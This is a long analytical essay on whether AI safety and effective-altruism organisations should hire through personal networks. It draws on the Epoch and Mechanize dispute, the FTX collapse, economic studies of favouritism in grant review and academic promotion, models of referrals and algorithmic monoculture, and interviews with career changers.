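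In its launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, Epoch described its mission as clarifying when and how AI might affect society as much as the industrial revolution did, in order to inform funders, policymakers and researchers. Epoch hadn't promised to slow AI down, and people who disagree about whether to do that can share its aim. After Mechanize launched, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that his staff held a range of views and that he had become more sceptical of AI risk since founding Epoch.

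At least in Barnett's case, this looks like an honest disagreement. He says he still holds to effective altruism's main principles, such as using evidence to do good and giving weight to the size of a problem. But someone can hold those principles without wanting to work on AI risk, and by 2023 an employer that required mission alignment had reason to question him closely. He had published his doubts under his own name, so the employer didn't need an informant to learn of them. People who felt betrayed seem to have inferred his commitment from where he worked and whom he knew, an inference that the critic of personal connections had warned against. Donors would have a stronger complaint if Epoch's leaders had told them something different in private, but nobody has shown that they did.

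The case is weaker evidence about referrals, because Besiroglu was a founder whom nobody referred, and Epoch invited public applications for its first two to four full-time jobs. More screening of beliefs might have kept Barnett out, but hiring only people who already accept one forecast creates a different problem for a forecasting organisation. One suggested compromise was to hire people with different views and agree beforehand on how they could use what they learned. Opponents replied that few independent-minded forecasters would accept limits on what they could do after leaving.

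Some critics also worried that people would stop speaking freely to forecasters if forecasters might use what they heard to build a company. Barnett denied that Mechanize would make meaningful use of data or tools from his earlier jobs. The critics had no evidence that it was, though one pointed out that the word "meaningful" still allowed for some use. Their worry was about discretion, which a person can have or lack regardless of their views on AI risk.

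### Who can keep a secret

Discretion matters to an employer whose staff hear about unpatched security flaws, dangerous research or things that employees of AI companies tell them in confidence. An interviewer can hardly assess it, because it consists largely of not repeating what one has been told, and a candidate can't offer a secret she has kept as evidence without breaking that confidence.

An acquaintance may have told the candidate something sensitive and never heard it repeated, or may have heard her repeat what others had told her. But people rarely trace a leak to its source, so an acquaintance can easily mistake an undetected leaker for a discreet person. Someone who gossips about friends may still keep technical secrets, or the reverse.

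Deciding what to publish is harder than keeping quiet, and former colleagues can report on how a candidate does it. In the discussion under *Announcing Epoch*, Sevilla recalled at least three occasions when Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as avoiding drawing attention to a topic. He also thought AI safety had become too secretive. A colleague who took part in those decisions would know how he weighed the harm of publishing against the benefit, and could say more about his discretion than a friend who only knew that he didn't gossip.

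Leaks are rare, which limits what even a well-informed network can do. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 candidates, 2% would leak, and the network flags 60% of those who would and 5% of those who wouldn't. It therefore flags 610 people, of whom 120 would leak.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would leak | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Would not leak | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All candidates | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

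Of the 9,390 candidates the network clears, 80 would leak, or about 0.85%, so the employer has more than halved its risk. But 490 of the 610 people it flags, about four in five, would not leak.

Rejecting everyone flagged turns away 490 trustworthy people to stop 120 leakers, so it makes sense if a leak does more than about four times as much harm as losing a trustworthy candidate. A leak surely does that much harm at a group that handles instructions for making pathogens. A group that publishes nearly everything it writes should probably ask more questions before it rejects anyone.

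The benefit also depends on how well the network knows the person. If it would catch only 10% of leakers, because nobody in it has ever trusted the candidate with anything, its approval lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.9%. "I've never heard anything bad about her" is often approval of this kind. A second informant, equally good and independent of the first, would cut the risk from 0.85% to about 0.36% among people both of them clear. If the second informant only repeats the first one's opinion, the employer may feel twice as sure, but the risk stays at 0.85%.

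Government security vetting tries to avoid these problems by collecting evidence that friends don't have. Investigators for an American security clearance look at debts, foreign ties, criminal record, drug and alcohol use and past handling of protected information. Debts matter because they give someone a reason to sell secrets, and friends rarely know how large they are. Investigators also interview people the candidate didn't name, which makes it harder for her to choose only informants who like her. The checks continue after she gets the clearance.

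Government vetting also gives the person investigated more protection. An American applicant who fails can usually see the reasons and appeal, while a candidate dropped because somebody's friend had doubts may never learn why. Vetting isn't reliable either. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. A charity with eight employees can't investigate a candidate's finances as a government can, but it can speak to a former colleague the candidate didn't suggest and ask what that person saw firsthand.

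### Judgment, and what people knew about FTX

Good judgment is perhaps the hardest of the three to recognise. Someone who chooses a research direction or advises a government on AI may not find out for years, if ever, whether the choice was wise. Interviewers tend to learn how well a candidate can defend a decision, but articulate people can defend bad decisions too.

A colleague may have watched the candidate make decisions before anyone knew the outcome, and can say whether she looked for objections, changed her mind when she should have and admitted mistakes. But even a close colleague has usually seen the outcomes of only a few of her decisions. For example, if good judges are right 70% of the time, mediocre ones are right 50% of the time, and there are equal numbers of each, a candidate who gets three out of three big decisions right has only a 73% chance of being a good judge. A colleague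 who shares her assumptions may also count a decision as right simply because he would have made it too.

Sam Bankman-Fried is the best-known case of effective altruists misjudging someone many of them knew. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and became one of the movement's largest donors. The exchange's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, started in February 2022 and committed more than $100 million to grants within months, some of it for AI safety. In November 2022 FTX collapsed with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, and the fund's staff resigned. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

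Some trusted people had doubted Sam Bankman-Fried for years. In 2018 a co-founder and a group of staff left his trading firm, Alameda Research, after a dispute about how he ran it. Time magazine reported in 2023 that people from this group had warned leading effective altruists that he was dishonest and ignored normal business controls. Some who heard the warnings reportedly took them for an ordinary start-up quarrel. The warnings came before FTX existed, so they were not about the later fraud there. A law firm's investigation found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, had known about that fraud.

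The network did collect relevant evidence from people who had worked with Bankman-Fried, but too few others acted on it. His apparent commitment was part of what reassured them. He had known effective altruists for about a decade, made little show of wealth and promised to give his fortune away. In text messages that became public through a lawsuit, Elon Musk asked the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and an adviser to the Future Fund, whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill replied that he did, and mentioned Bankman-Fried's dedication to humanity's long-term future. That was evidence of mission alignment, but Musk needed evidence of honesty and judgment with money.

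Bankman-Fried also filled the top jobs at his companies from his own circle. Gary Wang was a friend from maths camp and university, Nishad Singh was a school friend of his younger brother, and Caroline Ellison had worked with him at a trading firm. He knew all three well before he put them in charge, and all three later pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud. The loyalty and ability to keep secrets that a founder can easily value in old friends helped keep the fraud going.

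None of this gives a failure rate for trust networks. To calculate one, we would need to know how often people relied on a network as well as how often it failed them. If one person turned out to be a fraud among 20 whom effective altruists had trusted in the same way, the rate would be 5%, but among 2,000 it would be 0.05%. Nobody has counted how many people were trusted this way, and the cases people hear about are the ones that end in disaster.

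The comparison with other methods is missing too. Professional investors such as Sequoia Capital, Singapore's Temasek and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan put money into FTX, after whatever checks they made. Charities accepting a donor's money had less reason to investigate than an employer has before hiring someone, and less access to his accounts. But even a rare failure can be too expensive. If one in 2,000 decisions to trust someone led to an $8 billion loss, the average loss would be $4 million per decision. That would pay for extensive checks before anyone handles money on that scale, though the same reasoning doesn't extend to a research assistant, who can't do that kind of damage.

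In the 2022 argument, before FTX collapsed, a defender cited some evidence from the Future Fund in favour of personal connections. The fund had tried both an open call for applications and regranting, in which it gave trusted people money to pass on to projects they chose. It reported that regranting had produced significantly better results, and that most of the interesting applications to the open call came from people already in effective altruism or in the fields it funded. The critic accepted this as evidence against the original complaint, at least for grants. But the fund was judging its own choices after only a few months, and the comparison is about finding good projects and doesn't show whether the same network could judge the fund's owner.

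### Where the case for the network is strongest

The case for network-based hiring is strongest when a team of three or four people does sensitive work and one of them has worked closely with the candidate on something similar. In a team that size, a hire who needs constant checking takes up a large part of somebody's week. The team can't always give a stranger a realistic trial, because the task might expose the information it wants to protect. A colleague from a long project has already seen how the candidate behaved when she was tired, disagreed with her manager or found out something she wasn't supposed to pass on.

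A recruiter in biosecurity, where employers have similar worries about dangerous information, once hired many people in several weeks by asking current and former colleagues whom they had worked with. He thought the hires were excellent. When he also accepted recommendations based on friendship or reputation, the results were worse. This is one person's impression of his own hires, but it fits the oDesk finding about strong ties.

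Colleagues the recruiter respected often introduced him to promising people. When he asked whether they had worked with the person, or knew anyone who had, the answer was almost always no. He would have traded at least five of these introductions for one from somebody who had worked with the person. Many referrals that feel like first-hand knowledge are therefore a friend's opinion of someone the friend has met but not worked with.

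The earlier model of five acquaintances and 200 applicants can be used to estimate how much relying on second-hand accounts lowers the expected quality of a hire. In that model, first-hand knowledge had a correlation of 0.7 with a candidate's true quality. If a second-hand account has a correlation of 0.7 with the first-hand impression behind it, and adds only independent noise, its correlation with true quality is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The best of five people known second-hand then has an expected quality of 0.57, compared with 0.81 for the best of five former colleagues and 1.10 for the open round in the basic case. A director who has worked with none of the five therefore needs some other reason to skip the open round.

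## Information or favouritism: tests from academic science

People who have worked closely with a candidate usually know the most about her, and they are often the ones who most want her to get the job. Knowledge and favouritism can both help candidates with connections do well, so their success alone doesn't show which was responsible. Academic science is a good place to separate the two, because universities, journals and funders keep records of who judged whom, and later papers and citations give a rough measure of who deserved to be chosen.

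### Why a high success rate settles nothing

Hu and Huang (2022) found in *Connections and Scientific Grants* that researchers with a connection to a panel member are more likely to win grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation. The panel member may know more about the applicant, may be doing a favour, or may honestly overrate the kind of research they both do, which can distort a decision as badly as a favour does.

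When only a few candidates can win, even an unbiased evaluator will pick acquaintances more often, because his estimates of strangers stay close to the average and rarely reach a high threshold. In the earlier bell-curve model, with r = 0.7 for acquaintances and r = 0.4 for strangers, an evaluator who accepts anyone he estimates to be at least 0.5 standard deviations above average will accept 24% of the acquaintances and 11% of the strangers, although the two groups are equally good.

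### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for discrimination by looking at how people do after they are chosen instead of how often evaluators choose them. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains that this outcome test was meant to avoid a problem with comparing selection rates, which is that researchers can't adjust for everything relevant to the decision. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, for example, the bank probably held minority applicants to a higher standard.

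If the connected people who got the job later do better than the unconnected people who did, the evaluators' information outweighed any favouritism. If they do worse, favouritism outweighed the information. The table applies this test to the same made-up evaluator. In the last two rows, he lowers the bar for people he knows.

| Candidates | Bar | Share accepted | Average quality of those accepted |
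|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.5 | 11% | 0.69 |
| Acquaintances, same bar | 0.5 | 24% | 0.91 |
| Acquaintances, slightly lower bar | 0.3 | 33% | 0.76 |
| Acquaintances, much lower bar | 0 | 50% | 0.56 |

The test is correct in the second and fourth rows. In the third row the evaluator favours acquaintances, accepting some he would reject as strangers, but the test misses this because the acquaintances he accepts are still better on average than the strangers he accepts. It detects his favouritism only when his bar for acquaintances is below about 0.2.

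The test compares averages, but favouritism affects the marginal candidate, the weakest one who gets in. The test can therefore make a fair evaluator look biased. Suppose he accepts everyone who scores at least 70. The successful strangers score 70, 72 and 98, and the successful acquaintances score 75, 76 and 77. The strangers average 80 and the acquaintances 76, which looks like favouritism, although everyone had to meet the same threshold.

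Economists call this problem infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to jointly estimate the bar and the spread of risk in each group, and found that the simple outcome test can mislead in practice.

An employer has good reason to suspect a lower bar for acquaintances if they are both more likely to be selected and worse on average afterwards. A common bar can't produce both results if evaluators know at least as much about acquaintances as about strangers and their estimates follow a bell curve in both groups.

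### Grant reviewers who know the subject

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, committees of working scientists score grant applications. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) asked whether reviewers judge work close to their own more accurately or merely favour it. An earlier version, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the main NIH research grant, worth about $1.7 million on average.

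Li treated a reviewer and an applicant as connected if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Reviewers cite good scientists more, so comparing connected applicants with unconnected ones would be misleading. Each committee has permanent members, who serve four years and do most of the initial scoring, and temporary members, who have similar research records but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

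Li also found a way to measure the quality of rejected applications. Applicants for this grant have often nearly finished the research they describe, and they publish it whether or not they get the money. Li matched the titles of applications to papers that the applicant published around the same time, and counted the citations those papers later received. This avoids relying on the average winner. In simplified form, Li estimated

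chance of funding = constant + a × quality + b × connection + c × connection × quality.

Here b measures bias, the boost that connected applicants get however good they are. The term c measures expertise, or how much more strongly funding depends on quality when an influential reviewer knows the area.

Reviewers appeared both biased towards applicants they were connected to and better informed about their quality. Each additional connected permanent reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points through bias, against an average chance of about 21%. An increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation would have the same effect. The connected reviewer's influence also made funding more sensitive to quality, since 100 extra future citations raised the chance by 1.09 points when that reviewer was permanent, compared with 0.67 when the reviewer was temporary.

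Li then estimated what would happen if committees treated applicants with connected permanent reviewers as if they had none. About 2.7% of funding decisions would change, and the funded research would produce 2–3% fewer citations and publications. In the published version, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, which seems right given how small the gain is. Differences between committees were larger, and in the worst quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to get funded.

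This is weak support for a director who wants to hire her old colleague. The NIH bars applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on their applications, so Li was studying reviewers who knew the applicants' work, after the agency had excluded most of those who knew the applicants personally. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. If a whole scientific community overrates some researchers, it will cite them more, and a biased funding decision will look justified.

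In a blinded experiment cited in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016), however, reviewers were harsher on applications closer to their own expertise. Li's estimate also leaves out people who never apply. Li warned in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that a student from a minority group or a rural institution might see a "very clubby" field and decide not to enter it.

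### Advisers and thesis examiners in Spain

From 2002 to 2006, anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor at a Spanish public university had to pass a national exam before a committee of seven. Officials chose the members by lottery from the eligible professors in the discipline. The rules required evaluators to withdraw if they had a very close personal connection with a candidate, but of 832 professors drawn to judge their own doctoral students, only 22 stepped down.

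Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, used this lottery to measure how connections affected candidates' chances of promotion. Their working paper, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), covers 967 exams and nearly 32,000 applications. They compared the number of connections each candidate had on the committee with the number expected from a random draw. For example, two candidates might each have an adviser in the lottery, but only one of the advisers might be drawn.

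About 11% of candidates passed. The draw changed their chances as follows.

| Connection on the committee | Change in chance of promotion | Later research by those promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral adviser or co-author | +9 percentage points | Worse than that of others promoted |
| Colleague from the same university | +4 points | Worse |
| Weak tie, such as a member of the candidate's thesis committee | +2 points | Better, mainly among new associate professors |
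| Indirect tie, such as a shared co-author | No clear effect | – |

An adviser or co-author on the committee helped a candidate about as much as scoring one standard deviation higher on publications, citations, students advised and thesis committee service all at once. But candidates who passed with this help had weaker research records than others who passed, both before the exam and in the five years after it. The pattern reversed for weak ties. Among new associate professors, an additional weak tie was associated with later research about a quarter of a standard deviation better.

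The lottery deals with much of the infra-marginality problem. Chance decided whose adviser sat on the committee, so candidates with an adviser there should have been as good, on average, as those without one. An adviser surely knows at least as much about a former student as a stranger does. So when strong ties raise the chance of promotion and lower the quality of those promoted, the most natural explanation is that connected candidates were held to a lower standard.

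In the advisers' defence, they may have known that a candidate taught well or was generous with colleagues, which publications don't show. Zinovyeva and Bagues accept this possibility, but think such qualities would have to matter more than is plausible to explain the whole advantage. In a survey, eligible evaluators named publications as the most important factor in promotion.

Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, reanalysed the Spanish data without using anything that happened after the exams. Let x be how far a candidate's CV puts her above or below the bar, and v whatever else the committee can see but an economist can't. The committee promotes an unconnected candidate if x + v is at least zero, and a connected one if

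x + v + s + B ≥ 0,

where s is what it learns through the connection and B is the favour. The news in s is sometimes good and sometimes bad, and averages zero. A favour therefore helps every connected candidate, while information helps some with weak CVs and hurts some with strong ones. To an outsider who sees only CVs, information makes decisions about connected candidates look more random.

A 2024 revision of the paper found strong evidence of information in promotions to associate professor. For promotions to full professor, it found strong evidence of favours and no detectable information, presumably because everyone could already see what these candidates had done. In Italy, where the data covered promotions from 2012 to 2014, favours appeared at both levels, with weak evidence of a little information at the associate level. The method assumes that committees weigh CVs the same way for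 everyone, and it also needs an assumption about how v varies among unconnected candidates. Still, its results agree with the evidence from later publications, which rests on different assumptions.

### Editors' colleagues

Some of the best-known evidence for the information side comes from a study of journal editors. *Networks and productivity* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons, 2014) examined more than 50,000 articles in 30 economics and finance journals. While a professor edited a journal, his university colleagues published about twice as many papers in it as in other years. Those papers were cited more than others, even excluding self-citations and citations from the same journal. By the outcome test, the editors had used their connections to find good papers.

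*Network effects or rent extraction* (2022) disputes this reading. In a sample of 106 economics journals from 1990 to 2011, it attributes 73% of the increase in a department's papers to papers that board members wrote or co-wrote. Board members' solo papers got significantly fewer citations if they appeared in a journal on whose board the author sat. The study found no sign that board members had discovered good papers by colleagues that would otherwise have gone unpublished.

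Later evidence from a single journal, the *Journal of Human Resources*, also counts against the information explanation. In *Clubs and Networks in Economics*, Carrell, Figlio and Lusher found that authors' connections to editors and reviewers strongly influenced their decisions. For example, an editor was less likely to reject a paper without review if its author had been a colleague or had attended the same doctoral programme. They also found some evidence that published papers by authors with closer ties to the editor received fewer citations. The claim that editors' networks improve journals is therefore much less secure than the 2014 result suggested.

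### What tips the balance

Spanish advisers voted on their own students, whereas oDesk referrers only recommended people and somebody else decided whether to hire them. This may explain why the Spanish results seem to clash with the oDesk experiments, where referrals were most informative when the referrer was close to the worker. A former manager may therefore be the best source of information about a candidate but a poor choice to make the hiring decision.

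An AI safety director can ask a candidate's close friend what he saw her do, and leave the decision to people who have less reason to help her. If all four members of a team know the candidate, the director would have to borrow an assessor from another organisation.

Connections also mattered more in smaller Spanish disciplines, where candidates had more strong ties on the committee and each tie helped them more. Nearly 200 disciplines shared about 30,000 eligible professors, or roughly 150 each. AI safety has more people than that, with an estimated 600 technical researchers, but a specialism within it may have fewer.

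Evaluators may also be more careful when their mistakes affect them directly. A Spanish professor probably lost little if a former student stopped publishing after promotion. A director who hires a weak research manager will end up doing part of the manager's job. This is perhaps the best reason to expect less favouritism in AI safety hiring than in the Spanish exams, but it doesn't apply to a funder or senior researcher who presses another organisation to hire a friend. NIH reviewers also lose little from a bad grant, yet their knowledge still slightly outweighed their bias. None of these studies varied how much evaluators lose from their mistakes while holding everything else fixed, so the importance of this factor remains a guess.

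Evaluators learn more from a connection when a candidate has little public record, as they did with Spanish associate professors, but favouritism is also harder to detect when the quality of a hire's work takes a long time to become clear. An AI safety engineer's work can usually be judged within months, but it may never be clear whether a governance strategist's advice was good. Evaluators hiring strategists therefore have more need of inside knowledge and less protection against favouritism.

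On this evidence, the case for network-based hiring is strongest when a mentor describes a junior researcher's work to a panel the mentor doesn't sit on. It is weakest when a candidate's friends decide a senior appointment, because her record is already public and they can add little to it. Generalists hired from among a director's acquaintances fall in between. They often have no published work to look up, so a former colleague's account is valuable, but that colleague may also be the person making the hiring decision.

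### Testing AI safety's own hires

An AI safety organisation could run the outcome test on its own staff, but it would have to start keeping records before it made hiring decisions. It should record how each candidate entered the hiring process and how well each assessor knew them. It should list a former manager, a housemate and someone met once at a conference as different types of tie, rather than labelling them all "connected", because in Spain the type of tie reversed the result. Assessors should write down their scores before discussing them. The organisation should also keep any work-test grades and the final ranking, including rejected candidates.

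The ranking helps because the most useful comparison is between people close to the cut-off. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) compares candidates in neighbouring positions, who should be closer in quality when the list is long. If candidates' expected quality is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, neighbours differ by an average of 0.1 in a list of nine and 0.01 in a list of 99. An employer could compare the last person it hired with the first it turned down, if the rejected candidate took a similar job elsewhere and did work that others can see.

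Someone who doesn't know how each person was hired should rate each hire's work on the same scale after one year and again after three. People who have left should stay in the data. The organisation should also record who got the best projects and most supervision. Bramoullé and Huremović point out that the outcome test fails if being selected helps connected and unconnected people by different amounts. A director's old colleague might do better simply because she gives him more interesting work.

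A small organisation won't have enough hires to learn much from its own records. Researchers would need about 250 connected hires and 250 unconnected ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 63 of each to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. An eight-person group might never make that many hires, so organisations would have to pool their records. A large funder could make this easier by asking its grantees to keep records in the same format.

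Organisations could also copy the Spanish lottery. Before each hiring round, they could list which staff know which candidates and then draw lots for who sits on the panel. Over enough rounds, comparing candidates whose friends were drawn with those whose friends were not would show how much a friend on the panel helps a candidate. Later ratings of the people hired would help show whether panel members had useful information about their friends or were favouring them.

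## How capable outsiders are missed

An organisation can't learn anything about people it never considered by comparing its hires, or even its near misses. Some capable outsiders are missed because no employer looks at them. Others apply to several employers, and each wrongly rejects them. Organisations can't easily see either loss, so much of the argument about them rests on economic models. The evidence from AI safety itself comes mainly from interviews.

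### Extra chances

Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2020), in *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*, model a job market in which connected and unconnected workers are equally able on average. In Montgomery's model, unreferred workers were less able to begin with. Here any loss comes from how firms hire, which works as follows:

1. Each firm has one worker about to retire, who recommends one person from the next generation.
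2. The firm learns exactly how good that person is and decides whether to hire him.
3. A firm that doesn't hire its referral can take one person at random from an open pool, without knowing how good that person is. The pool contains everyone who had no referral and everyone whose referral didn't lead to a job.

The single random draw represents the difficulty of finding and assessing strangers. A referred worker gets at least one extra chance, because if the firm turns him down, he joins the pool and may still be hired from it.

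A firm does best to hire its referral if he is better than the average person in the pool. Let p be the share of workers with no referral, m the average ability of all workers, and F(t) the share of workers whose ability is below t. If the pool is worth hiring from, the bar for referrals is the value of t at which

t = [p × m + (1 − p) × F(t) × (average ability below t)] / [p + (1 − p) × F(t)].

The right-hand side is the average ability in the pool. Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half the workers have a referral. The bar is about 41. Workers without a referral average 50, but they share the pool with referred workers whom firms have rejected, who average about 21 and lower the pool's average. Economists call this a lemons effect, after the American slang for a bad used car, because bad cars lower the price of all used cars when buyers can't tell which are good.

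So a referred worker with an ability of 45 gets a job at once, although he is below average, while an unreferred worker with an ability of 95 waits in a pool where firms value everyone at 41.

The firms in this model are acting sensibly. Bolte and colleagues prove that the bar firms choose maximizes total output, given who has a referral and how hard it is to search. Even if a firm could see the ability of the person it drew from the pool, referred workers would still have an advantage because they would have more chances to be seen.

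### Ten referrals among 20 people

Referrals concentrate on the same people when workers mostly recommend their own group and one group already holds most of the jobs. A worker's first referral gives a firm useful information about him. A second referral to another firm adds nothing to total output, because one firm would have hired him anyway if he is good, and both firms turn him down if he is weak.

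Suppose ten employees each recommend one of 20 people at random. Some people get two or three recommendations, so on average only about 8.0 get any. If the employees choose at random within a favoured group of k people, who are no more able on average than the rest, the expected number with at least one referral is

k × [1 − (1 − 1/k)^10].

This gives about 6.5 people when the favoured group has ten members and 4.5 when it has five. The table shows the model's results for a large market with the same proportions, two candidates for each job, and ability again spread evenly from 0 to 100. The figures are illustrative.

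| Who gets the ten referrals | People vetted | Average ability in the pool | Average ability of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different people | 10.0 | 41.4 | 58.6 |
| Random choice among all 20 | 8.0 | 43.6 | 56.4 |
| Random choice among a favoured ten | 6.5 | 45.1 | 54.9 |
| Random choice among a favoured five | 4.5 | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| Nobody (no referrals) | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Concentrating referrals improves the pool because firms vet and reject fewer people, but Bolte and colleagues prove that in their basic model this improvement never makes up for the lost vetting. Even the most concentrated referrals in the table, however, lead to better hires than no referrals. A critic of network-based hiring can use the model to argue for spreading referrals more widely, but not for abolishing them.

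The average loss per job is modest, but the difference for individual outsiders is large. In the fourth row, someone with an ability of 90 gets a job about 94% of the time if she belongs to the favoured group and about 43% if she doesn't.

In the same row, the favoured people who get jobs have an average ability of 59 and the others who get jobs average 50, only because firms vetted more of the favoured group before hiring them. Bolte and colleagues warn that people can misjudge a group's ability when they judge it by its employed members. An AI safety director who compared her insider and outsider hires might wrongly conclude that insiders are more able and consider even fewer outsiders.

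People may also fail to refer someone they know. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder found that men in Malawi referred few women unless the employer asked for them, even when the men were paid according to how well the person they referred performed. They also found that women didn't refer enough well-qualified women to make up for this.

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on professional background in AI safety. If the result carries over, a director who asks her staff for "anyone good" will get different names than if she asks for someone good who has run a large department. The more specific request might then help employers find some outsiders one step beyond the people their staff usually suggest.

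### When concentration does little harm

The argument that concentrated referrals lower output depends on several assumptions, and Bolte and colleagues describe cases where it fails or weakens.

Suppose the minimum wage is higher than what workers could get elsewhere, and employers have stopped hiring from the open pool because it contains too many rejected candidates. Concentrating referrals reduces the number of rejected candidates in the pool, which may persuade employers to hire from it again. Total output rises if the extra hires are worth more than the lost vetting.

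In another example, workers choose whether to pay for training that gives them a 90% chance of becoming productive. When training is cheap, output is highest if the two groups start with nearly equal employment. When it costs seven and a half times as much, members of the group with fewer jobs and referrals never train. Output is then highest when the advantaged group has the biggest lead, because the workers who train get the most referrals. But the disadvantaged workers avoid training partly because they expect little benefit from it, so the example also shows how closure can last indefinitely.

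The exception most relevant to AI safety is homophily in ability, the tendency of workers to refer people of similar ability to themselves. In one example, there are two workers for every job and half of the workers are able. If referrals are unrelated to ability, able workers eventually hold two-thirds of the jobs. If 80% of referrals go to someone of the referrer's own ability level, that share rises to about 74%. Bolte and colleagues think their main conclusions still hold with homophily in ability, but it gives employers a better reason to rely on good workers' contacts.

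The Kolkata and oDesk experiments found some of this homophily, or something that looks like it. A defender of network-based hiring can therefore say that the favoured group in AI safety isn't a random selection of equally able people, since its members know the field and have had to impress good researchers. This objection is reasonable for research jobs, where the referrer does similar work, but weaker for a head of finance, whose work researchers may be unable to judge even if they know the person socially.

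### Five employers with one opinion

An advertised job gives an outsider a chance to be considered, but she can still be missed if employers all make the same mistakes. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good candidate half the time. All five reject her in about 3% of cases (0.5^5) if they judge independently, but in 50% of cases if they all rely on one shared opinion.

Each employer is wrong equally often whether the employers share one opinion or judge independently, and a good candidate receives 2.5 offers on average either way. But when they share one opinion, half the good candidates receive five offers, of which they can accept only one, and the other half receive none. Even occasional sharing has a large effect. If the employers rely on one opinion 30% of the time and judge independently otherwise, they all reject a good candidate in about 17% of cases.

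The idea comes from research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model firms that take turns, in random order, hiring the highest-ranked remaining candidate. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for every firm. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises their finding that firms that share an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that judge independently but less accurately.

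Made-up figures help explain this surprising result. Suppose two firms have one job each, and one candidate is outstanding. If both firms use the same ranking, it puts her first 60% of the time. The rest of the time it has usually underrated her badly, and it puts her second in only a quarter of those cases, so she gets a job 70% of the time overall. If each firm instead makes its own ranking, and puts her first only half the time, she gets a job at least 75% of the time, because a firm that underrates her doesn't affect how the other ranks her.

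Applying this to AI safety means comparing an algorithm's list to a person's reputation among employers who talk to each other. The two differ in important ways, because directors have private evidence, disagree about what good research looks like and can change their minds after meeting someone. The analogy fits best when a few people have passed on a poor first impression of a candidate.

A complete outsider has no reputation for employers to share. Employers are more likely to make the same mistake about her because they look for the same signals. According to MATS Research, they give a lot of weight to evaluations from known AI safety researchers but see little value in ordinary academic references, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant. This is sensible for any one employer, who can interpret praise from someone whose standards he knows. But a scientist whose referees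 are unknown in the field then faces the same disadvantage with every employer.

Total losses may still be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to seriously threaten overall welfare in that model, but leaves the question open for others. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* finds that firms using the same ranking can do much better if they account for competition over the top candidates instead of all interviewing the same people.

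A field can fill its jobs with good candidates and still shut the same people out of all of them. If those hired are as good as those excluded, most of the harm falls on the excluded people. The field loses more when jobs stay empty or go to weaker candidates, so the harm to AI safety depends partly on whether employers have jobs they can't fill.

### Experienced people trying to get in

In 2026 the interviewers who had studied how organisations hire generalists did 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven with leaders of organisations and people who recruit or match candidates. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and operations, described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt it.

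One candidate had about 15 years of experience in senior digital product roles, but organisations couldn't think of a way to use those skills. Another went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Nine candidates didn't know which signals employers were looking for. Three organisations admitted they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field.

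Five people on the hiring side described values questions that depended on familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had joined and how fluently they used the field's vocabulary. Such questions confuse familiarity with mission alignment. They also lead different employers to reject the same people, even if the employers never discuss a candidate.

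A short first look makes it even harder to see the value of unfamiliar experience. One organisation received 670 applications for a special projects job. Across the field, estimates of the time spent on each candidate ranged from 30 seconds to five minutes. At those rates, reading all 670 would take between six and 56 hours. Thirty seconds may be enough to notice a familiar employer or training programme, but hardly enough to work out how running a county health department might prepare someone for an AI safety job.

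A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, reported hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The specialist objected that public health workers regularly have to make decisions about new problems with little information. Yet the governance employers and funders interviewed by MATS Research named policy knowledge combined with direct government experience as their main skills gap. These were different people discussing different jobs, so their views don't necessarily conflict, but a candidate who heard both could have no idea whether a government career would help.

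The candidates' accounts are detailed, but they come from a self-selected group. Most volunteered after reading the interviewers' first article, which described problems with AI safety hiring, so people who had entered easily had less reason to respond. To see how large the effect could be, suppose 30 out of 100 career changers get in easily and 70 struggle. If 5% of those who got in easily and 20% of those who struggled volunteer for an interview, only about 10% of those interviewed will say it was easy.

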